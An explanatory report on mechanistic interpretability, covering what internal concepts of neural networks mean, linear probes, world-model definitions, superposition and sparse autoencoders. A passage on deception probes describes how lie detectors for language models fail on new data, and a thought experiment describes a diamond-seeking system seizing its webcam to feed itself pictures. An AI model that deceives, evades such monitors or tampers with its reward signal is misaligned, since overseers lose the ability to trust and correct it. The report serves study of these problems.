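# What the Internal Concepts of Neural Networks Mean, and How They Are Found

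## Activations, concepts and the question of what they mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. People choose the kind of steps and their order, but most of the numbers that govern the steps, often billions of them, come from training, an automatic process that adjusts the program until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers who look inside trained networks report patterns that seem to stand for something, such as the layout of a game board, the mood of a product review, or the energy of a swinging pendulum. Finding and checking such patterns is a technical problem, but there is also a philosophical question about what makes it correct to say that a pattern means a happy reviewer and not merely the words that happy reviewers tend to use.

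Both questions arise because nobody programs the internal workings of a trained network by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what networks can do and what anyone understands of how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability, the research programme they cover, tries to narrow this gap by studying a network's internal mechanisms together with its behaviour.

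### A network that steers a vacuum cleaner

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes an imaginary network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The network takes a camera image of the living room and outputs motor commands. In between, it computes something that matches the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and that position is enough to determine how the robot should move.

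Suppose the camera delivers a grey image of 32 by 32 dots, or 1,024 brightness values, and the network's first layer has 200 neurons. Each neuron has a number, called a weight, for every brightness value. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting 200 numbers, one per neuron, are the layer's activation for that image. The next layer takes these numbers as its input and does the same kind of calculation with its own weights, and so on up to the last layer, where two neurons set the speeds of the left and right wheels. In symbols, each step is h′ = σ(Wh + b), where h is one layer's activation, h′ the next layer's, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and σ the fixed function.

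At the start, the weights are random and the robot drives into the furniture. Training needs a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an output is. An algorithm then adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, over millions or billions of examples (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Nothing in this procedure includes a floor plan. If a middle layer develops a pattern that follows the robot's position, that is because the pattern helped with steering or was a by-product of something else that did.

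Such a pattern might be a weighted sum of the middle layer's 200 numbers that rises steadily as the robot moves from the west wall to the east wall, whichever way it faces. The weights define a direction in the 200-dimensional space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far an activation lies along it. No single neuron has to track the robot's position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains directions in language models in the same way, but cautions that a large value can mean different things for different directions. A large value along a "furriness" direction may mean that the model represents the input as very furry, while one along a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction can only mean that the model strongly represents the input as being about the bridge, not that the input contains a lot of Golden Gate Bridge.

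### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state stands for. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the vacuum cleaner, the vehicle is a direction in activation space (or the activation's value along it) and the content is the robot's distance from the west wall. If the network reuses that direction across many images, taken in different lighting and from all over the room, then the vehicle and content together make up an internal concept.

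Much writing on neural networks uses the word "feature" both for things inside the network and for things in the world. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In their 2020 work on image networks, Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. They also write of "dog related features, including heads", and a dog's head is in the world. Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for properties such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in activation space.

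Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the confusion hides two lines of research that need different evidence. One is about contents, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about real objects or only how words are distributed in text. The other is about vehicles, such as whether a given content sits in one neuron or in a direction spread over many. Answering one question does not answer the other. Even people who use "feature" strictly for vehicles disagree about whether it refers to single neurons, directions or components of a circuit (a part of the network responsible for some behaviour). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to a real dispute about the right level at which to analyse a network, which better vocabulary will not settle.

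"Representation" has a similar problem. In machine learning it often means any activation, so every network trivially represents its input. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term, and they doubt that any single definition would satisfy even everyone who wrote the paper. The term needs a stricter meaning if "the network represents its position" is to explain anything about where the robot goes.

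### Three tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests for neural networks. The tests apply to the activations at one layer, which the network computes from the input and the rest of the network turns into an output. To represent a property of the input, these activations should carry information about it, the rest of the network should use that information to perform its task, and it should be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

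An activation can carry information about a property, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). One standard measure of this is mutual information, I(H;Z) = Σ p(h,z) log [p(h,z) / (p(h)p(z))], where h ranges over activations and z over values of the property. It is zero exactly when the activation doesn't help in guessing the property. Carrying information is a weak requirement for representation. Baker and colleagues observe that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. The standard also does little to settle what an activation represents. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information at once about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the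 texture of a surface.

The test of use rules out information that a network carries but does not use. For example, a middle layer of the vacuum cleaner's network might still carry the colour of the carpet from the camera image, although the wheel speeds do not depend on it. To test whether the network uses the east–west direction, a researcher intervenes by shifting the activation along that direction and leaving everything else alone, then checks whether the wheels respond as they would if the robot stood further east. Neuroscientists apply the same standard to brains. Part of the evidence that one region of a monkey's visual cortex represents motion is that interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving.

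The possibility of error is the hardest of the three to pin down. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for a cup that is on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But swapping left and right leaves mutual information unchanged, so measuring it cannot reveal the error. Millière and Buckner give the classic philosophical version, in which flies and occasionally bees trigger the same state in a frog's brain. If the state stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

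Harding wants to allow for activations that misrepresent the input, because a network's failures need explaining too. In one of her examples, the language network BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation, right or wrong, makes sense only if an activation can represent "verb" when the input is a noun.

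*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this test out of its list for diagnosing whether a state represents, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The paper also objects that Harding ties her criteria to one task at a time, which makes them less general. The first objection seems fair when deciding whether a state represents. It is less persuasive when deciding what the state represents, because without the possibility of error nothing separates "fly" from "fly or bee".

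Calling something an error requires a standard of correctness, and the network's workings may not supply one. Suppose the activation that normally goes with standing by the bookcase also appears in one similar-looking corner by the wardrobe, and there the robot turns the wrong way and hits the wardrobe door. The natural description is that the network represented the robot as being in the wrong place. Another is that the activation stands for "by the bookcase or in the wardrobe corner", so it was correct, and the network steers badly in that corner. Only the second description fits what the network does in every case.

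*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through such a case, in which a network almost but not quite carries out a simple algorithm, and concludes that misrepresentation depends on having some reason to prefer the less accurate description. For example, the simpler description might predict better, or the larger system might treat the output as a mistake and correct it. Harding regards the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. They narrow down the candidates, but something else has to determine the content.

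### Three things called "dynamics"

One proposal for what more is needed appeals to how states change. A system's dynamics, or update rule, is the rule by which one state leads to the next. A network that models a changing world involves at least three such rules. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, distinguish dynamics "on" a network from dynamics "of" a network, and both from the use of machine learning to study an outside system with its own dynamics.

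Dynamics on the network are the changes in its activation as it runs with fixed weights. The activation changes from layer to layer by the rule given above, or from moment to moment if the network feeds its own activation back in along with the next camera image. With this feedback, the rule is h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), where h(t) is the activation and x(t) the image at time t. The vacuum cleaner could then in principle keep track of its position for a while with the lens covered.

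The dynamics of the network is training, which changes the weights by a rule such as θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of all weights and constants, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each entry of θ, and η is a small step size. The weights stop changing when training ends.

The robot's next position in the room depends on its current position, its wheel speeds, friction and whether a wall stops it. This rule would be the same if the network did not exist.

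The three kinds of dynamics interact. Training changes the weights, and the weights fix the rule by which the network runs. Once training has set its parameters, this rule is called the learned dynamics. It may come to mirror how the robot moves, but this has to be checked, and loose talk of "the dynamics" can make it seem automatic. For example, physics keeps the energy of a frictionless pendulum constant, but a network trained on films of pendulums may not keep its internal representation of energy constant from one step to the next.

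### Why it matters: pointing at diamonds

Much of this work is motivated by the hope of specifying an AI system's goals directly. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggests that if programmers could find the part of the system's internal model of the world that stands for diamonds, they could write "make diamonds" as a goal, without reinforcement learning or some other indirect way of instilling it. Diamond is a deliberately easy example because it has a crisp definition, which human values lack. The article *ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

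Even so, the article finds no general way to get a count of diamonds from the internals of a successful predictor. An idealised system with unlimited computing power could search through all kinds of programs for those that best predict what its webcam will show. Such a program's outputs are known to be predictions of the webcam's signal, but everything between input and output is unlabelled. The programmers can't rely on the outputs alone, because a system whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds may do best by taking over the webcam and feeding it pictures.

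Suppose the search for the vehicle succeeds anyway. The model represents carbon atoms as "type 6" objects, each with a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and the goal counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type. Then the system learns nuclear physics and moves to a model without basic carbon atoms. A person would say that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along and carry on. According to the article, no known formula would make a machine do the same. The article also predicts that the problem will appear well before any new physics, as soon as the system finds a more efficient way to encode what it already represents.

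This is a thought experiment, but a version of the problem arises in existing networks. Williams and colleagues discuss attempts to catch language models lying by using their activations to tell whether a statement is true. The activations in the original experiment would look the same whether the direction that researchers found represents truth or something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. If it represents truth, the detector may keep working on new kinds of statement, but otherwise it can fail without warning.

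Williams and colleagues consider it still an open question what determines a state's content, and this report weighs four candidate answers. According to the first, which is based on behaviour, a state has whatever content best makes sense of what the whole system does. According to the second, content depends on causal role, meaning what causes the state inside the network and what the state causes in turn. On the third, a historical view that philosophers call teleosemantics, a state stands for what training selected it to track, through the links that training gave it to the world. The fourth is based on change over time. On this view, a state would stand for a pendulum's angle because the network's update rule changes the state's value in the same way that the laws of motion change the angle.

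## Reading a chosen concept with a probe

All four answers apply to a vehicle that somebody has already found. One way to find a vehicle is to choose the content first and search the network for something that matches it. A researcher trains a probe, which is a simple, usually linear function that predicts the chosen quantity from activations. The researcher needs a clear definition of the concept and good labels for it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing can therefore find only concepts that someone was already looking for.

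### Fitting and scoring

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a middle layer of the vacuum cleaner's network encodes how far east of the room's centre the robot is. They take pictures with the robot's camera from many spots and label each one with the measured distance, counting west as negative. They run every image through the network and record the layer's activation. Then they find one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum of each activation is as close as possible to its label. Finally, they test these weights on images that were not used to choose them.

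A two-neuron layer is enough to show the fitting step. Suppose four images produce the activations (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0), and the measured distances are 2, −1, 1 and 0 metres. The first image requires a weight of 2 on the first neuron, and the second requires a weight of −1 on the second neuron. These weights also give the correct distances for the other two images, because 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 0 = 0. The candidate vehicle is the direction in activation space defined by the weights (2,−1).

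Real measurements don't fit this neatly, so researchers usually minimise the squared error. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses a common variant called ridge regression, with the solution W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. Here A holds one activation per row, Y holds the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights. In the example, AᵀA has the rows (2,1) and (1,2), and AᵀY is (3,0). The solution is (2,−1) with λ = 0 and (1.125, −0.375) with λ = 1. The penalty makes the probe fit the four images worse, but also makes it less likely to fit noise in the data.

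Such accidents are a serious problem in layers of realistic size. With 200 neurons and only four images, some set of weights would almost always reproduce even made-up labels exactly, so the probe has to be scored on held-out data. For quantities such as distance, the usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average true value. If two new images have activations (2,1) and (1,2), the probe predicts 3 and 0. If the true distances are 3 and 1, then R² = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

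*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) probes robot-control models for the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it is handling. R² has no lower limit, and a probe that extrapolates badly can score far below −1, so the paper reports any score below −1 as −1. It also holds out whole episodes rather than single video frames, because neighbouring frames look almost alike and a random split of frames would test the probe on near-copies of its training data.

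### Control tasks

When the inputs are sentences, held-out data can also contain near-copies of the training data, because the same words recur. A probe for parts of speech might do well on new sentences by recognising each word and recalling its usual label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how well a probe can memorise labels in this way. They give every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps this tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The network's training could not have arranged its activations to suit these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

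Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. On activations from the language network ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising the random tags. Low selectivity leaves it unclear where the probe's success came from, but it does not show that the network lacks the property.

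Memorisation does not always explain a probe's accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses control tasks on small networks that track, for example, whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. With labels shuffled across sequences, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

A control task doesn't show which of several correlated properties a probe is reading. If the living room's only window is on the east side, a probe for "east" may be reading brightness, and it can still pass the control task easily.

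### A definition built around the probe

Li and colleagues, who invented the vacuum cleaner, use probes to define what it is for a network to contain a "world model". Write the network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, and split it at some layer into f = f₂ ∘ f₁, so that f₁ turns an input into an activation in the space Z and f₂ turns the activation into an output. The inputs come from a world W through an observation function α, which for the robot is the camera. Then Z contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

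φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In the robot example, φ maps the real living room to a position on the floor plan, and g is the probe. The equation holds when going from the room through the camera, the early layers and the probe gives the same position as measuring the room directly. Li and colleagues expect it to hold only approximately in practice. They require only that M capture the current state of the world, not that the network can predict how an action would change it.

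Both functions have to be simple. If g could be arbitrarily complex, it might compute the position itself from whatever traces of the camera image survive in the activation. Its success would then show little more than that the image contained enough information and the early layers had not destroyed it. If φ could be anything, one could define the sum of the first seven neurons as a property of the room and conclude that every network models the world perfectly. For g, "simple" can mean linear, or reading a single neuron. For φ, it often has to mean something that people can understand or label, a criterion that Li and colleagues admit is vague. This criterion also excludes any regularity that people have no concept for, however much the network relies on it.

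Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude the remaining trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input. If a weighted sum of the camera's brightness values already gave the robot's position, finding the position in a middle layer would not show that the earlier layers had learned to compute it. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can compute M from the output. This excludes a network trained to report the robot's position, which would contain the position because of that training.

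The first condition is hard to meet. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change by a fixed smooth rule. If n numbers describe such a system's state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to form a smooth, reversible copy of the whole state. Two numbers, angle and speed, describe a swinging pendulum, so five readings of its angle are enough. A network that receives these readings may appear to have derived the pendulum's full state when its input already contained that information.

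### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether a text was positive or negative, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe used surprisingly few neurons, and one of them carried almost all of the signal. A simple threshold on this neuron classified IMDB film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 neurons.

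In the definition's terms, W contains the reviewers and their moods, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, φ is a human labeller's verdict, and g reads the value of one neuron. The model is emergent, since the next character of a review carries almost no information about its sentiment. It is less clear whether the model is learned. No single character indicates the sentiment, but Radford and colleagues also list an older classifier that used words and short phrases and scored 91.87% on the same reviews. Whether sentiment was "already in the input" seems to depend on whether one describes the input as characters or as words.

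Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the probe's inputs and trained the probe again. Accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of short film reviews, a hundred neurons picked at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Li and colleagues say this doesn't affect their argument, and that seems right, because a neuron can carry information about sentiment even if many others do too.

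Another of Donnelly and Roegiest's results is harder to dismiss. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, the accuracy of the probe on all neurons dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. One added word would hardly change a human reader's opinion of the reviewer's mood that much. At least for this probe, "the sentiment of the last few words" is a better description of what it was reading than "the sentiment of the writer".

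### Maps of the world in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and recorded the activation at the end of each name. A ridge probe then predicted latitude and longitude for held-out places with an R² of 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest. Probes with a hidden layer did only slightly better.

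Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. The model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe, which is fitted to true coordinates, might assign each country its average position. To test this, they fitted probes with whole countries left out. On an error scale where random guessing scores 0.5, the largest model's average error for places in a country rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when that country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

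Li and colleagues object that the map may come from the statistics of text. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a network that stores these associations will have one too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this can happen. They assume that two place names occur together with frequency P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)C(d), where P(i) and P(j) are how often each name occurs and C depends only on the distance d between the places. They study word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from such counts alone. For evenly spaced places, they prove that the main components of these vectors vary like waves across the map, and that the longest waves are the strongest. A linear probe can add waves of different lengths to approximate a straight line,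 and so recover a coordinate. For the US states, which are not evenly spaced, they computed the components numerically and found similar patterns in real word vectors and in language models.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result word vectors can explain. It repeated the experiment with the same places, but replaced the activations with the average of fixed vectors for the words in each name. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59. With vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, R² rose to 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same places. The typical error with the entry vectors was still much larger, at 2,448 km compared with 758 km for the model.

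Barenholtz also shows that a high R² is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of about 0.96, higher than for any of the language models. A map should also capture where places lie within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for one common set of word vectors. With whole continents held out, every method did worse than guessing the average, but this is a harsh test, since a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training data.

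The objection shows that a high R² isn't enough to infer that a model has a map, but, as Barenholtz says, it doesn't show that the models lack one. The objection also doesn't fit the "learned" condition well. The model's input is a place name, not a table of co-occurrence counts, so the model must have learned the associations in training. It's uncertain whether the model learned anything more than associations, and Llama-2's modest advantage within countries could be a sign of either. The same doubt applies to feelings, because Barenholtz found that word vectors could also separate descriptions of pain from similar sentences without pain, though less well than language models do.

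### Probes on new data

Researchers have tested truth and deception probes outside their training data more than any other kind, because people hope to use them as lie detectors. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best probe scored 0.722 on two new datasets combined.

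The probes scored very differently on the two datasets in that average. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the easier dataset, but none scored above 0.706 on the harder one. In the training data and the easier dataset, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answers, and only the instructions before them make an answer deceptive. In the harder dataset, the deception is in the answer itself. The probes may have learned to recognise instructions to deceive.

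Better training data can fix some failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes failed when the style of the text changed, but that probes trained on a variety of styles reached about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Varied data does not help if the labels still don't distinguish two properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a task in which a model must tell a secret truthfully to an ally and say the opposite to a rival. If the probe's training examples involve only allies, "true" and "what the task says to answer" always have the same label. A probe that learned the second property then does worse than chance at detecting truth when the model faces a rival, even though a suitable probe could still detect it from the same activations.

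Sometimes a probe may fail because of the activations it reads. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, and trained fresh probes on the altered versions. On simple statements, the AUC started at 0.96 or more and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. The probes were trained and tested on the same kind of altered text, so a mismatch between the two can't explain the drop. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true also worked less well as the wording became stranger, which suggests that information about truth had been lost, not just moved elsewhere in the model.

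### Decodable but not used

Even a probe that works on every new dataset shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. In the two-neuron example, suppose that the next layer takes input only from the second neuron. The probe with weights (2,−1) still recovers the robot's position exactly. Yet the network steers the same way for (1,0), when the robot is two metres east of the centre, as for (0,0), when it is at the centre. The probe's score would be just as high if the network did use position to steer.

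For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses. To test such a hypothesis, researchers have to intervene on the network. When Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at 1, their network generated positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative. Researchers have done similar experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

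## Finding a network's own units: neurons and learned dictionaries

To find concepts that nobody has thought to probe for, researchers can study what each part of the network responds to. Neurons are the obvious parts to try first. A researcher runs a large collection of images or texts through the network, picks out those that activate a given neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common.

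Some neurons respond to images that look very different but share a theme. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a neuron in CLIP, a network that relates images to text, which responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. A neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, was more puzzling because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire for mixtures such as poetry and dice.

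If most neurons were like this, reading a network one neuron at a time would reveal little. A high value on the cat-and-car neuron could mean the picture shows either a cat or a car, and knowing one of the neuron's uses would not help in guessing the next.

### Three features in two neurons

For several years the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that has its own direction in activation space. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers built toy models, which are very small networks. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, one can fully understand where polysemantic neurons come from in these models. Superposition can occur with just three features and two neurons.

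Two neurons give a plane of possible activations. Place three directions in it, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each has length 1, and each pair has a dot product of −1/2. For d₁ and d₂, for example, it is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2. If the three features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activation is h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. A later layer can read the first feature by taking the dot product of h with d₁:

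h·d₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2.

The last two terms are interference from the other features. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. When the first and second features are both present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the later layer recovers the right two features at half their strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

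Superposition therefore helps only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain only one, so the features rarely interfere with each other. Larger layers also have room for many more features with little overlap, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03, positive or negative.

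Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first has the value 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the others, while the second has the values 0, 0.87 and −0.87. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read each feature without interference. Both neurons still respond to both features, because the directions don't line up with the neurons. This is a good reason to keep the two terms separate, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. Superposition was one hypothesis to explain the cat-and-car neuron.

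Evidence from language models was mixed from early on. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven models, using probes limited to a few neurons each. Early layers seemed to store many features in superposition, but some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context.

### Learning a dictionary

If features overlap, the useful units are directions that nobody has labelled, and a researcher has to recover them from activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few items in a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list f of item strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation ĥ:

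f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Wf + b

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one dictionary item, a direction of length 1. Wₑ is the encoder's own table of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts all of these to lower the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. The columns need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink this term by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths.

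The three features above show why this can work. A dictionary made up of d₁, d₂ and d₃ rebuilds the activation d₂ with a single item of strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary made up of the two neurons' axes, each in its positive and negative direction, would need one item at strength 0.5 and another at 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. So training favours the three directions that the network uses, even though nobody specified them in advance.

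The same arithmetic can also lead the autoencoder to learn an item that the network does not store. Suppose the first feature is "red", the second is "car", and red cars are common in the data. The activation for a red car, d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2), also has length 1. Rebuilding it from "red" and "car" adds 2λ to the loss, but a fourth dictionary item pointing in its direction would add only λ. An autoencoder with spare capacity can therefore lower its loss by adding "red car" to its dictionary, although the network stores only "red" and "car". The loss favors short descriptions of activations, and the shortest description may not use the parts that the network computes with.

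Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers used dictionary learning to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language (*Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*). The neurons themselves were much harder to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale up to 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

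### Neither unique nor complete

The optimism did not last. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams that made dictionaries for the same model got different results. Features were also less specific than their labels. One that researchers had taken to mean "God" could fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to religion.

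In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training started. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only about 30% of their features. If a dictionary listed the network's own units, the starting numbers should have made little difference.

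In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether the dictionary items were basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the items in the first one's dictionary, and it split an item for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger dictionaries contained information missing from smaller ones. So a dictionary's size, which the researcher chooses, partly determines which concepts the network appears to have.

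Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained networks. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a dictionary can pick out the inputs that contain a certain word. A feature may therefore be readable because of patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned, much as a rough map of the world could be recovered from Barenholtz's word vectors without a language model.

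*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, compared probes on dictionary items with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The tests included conditions that ought to favour a good dictionary, such as few examples, wrong labels and a change in the kind of data. The dictionaries had no consistent advantage.

This last comparison is a little unfair to dictionaries, because it starts from a labelled concept, while their main purpose is to find concepts that nobody has labelled. Researchers still use them for that. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers dictionaries for recent models from Google and Alibaba. However, the 2025 results rule out treating the items in any one dictionary as the list of a network's concepts.

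### Back to the neurons

Dictionaries are imperfect and take a lot of compute to train, so it was worth checking how poorly neurons work as units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word separately after other parts of the model have moved information between words. It found that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as dictionary items, and that about 100 of them were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task.

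*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, made the much broader claim that superposition had been the wrong explanation. Cammarata had helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. That paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination of dog neurons.

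Cammarata's main evidence about image networks comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable. When he added newer architectural features and kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions stood for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron when they run short of neurons, since the smallest versions should then have done so the most.

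Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new uses branch out from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last uses unrelated. Bad tools can also make a neuron's uses seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have unrelated uses but was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

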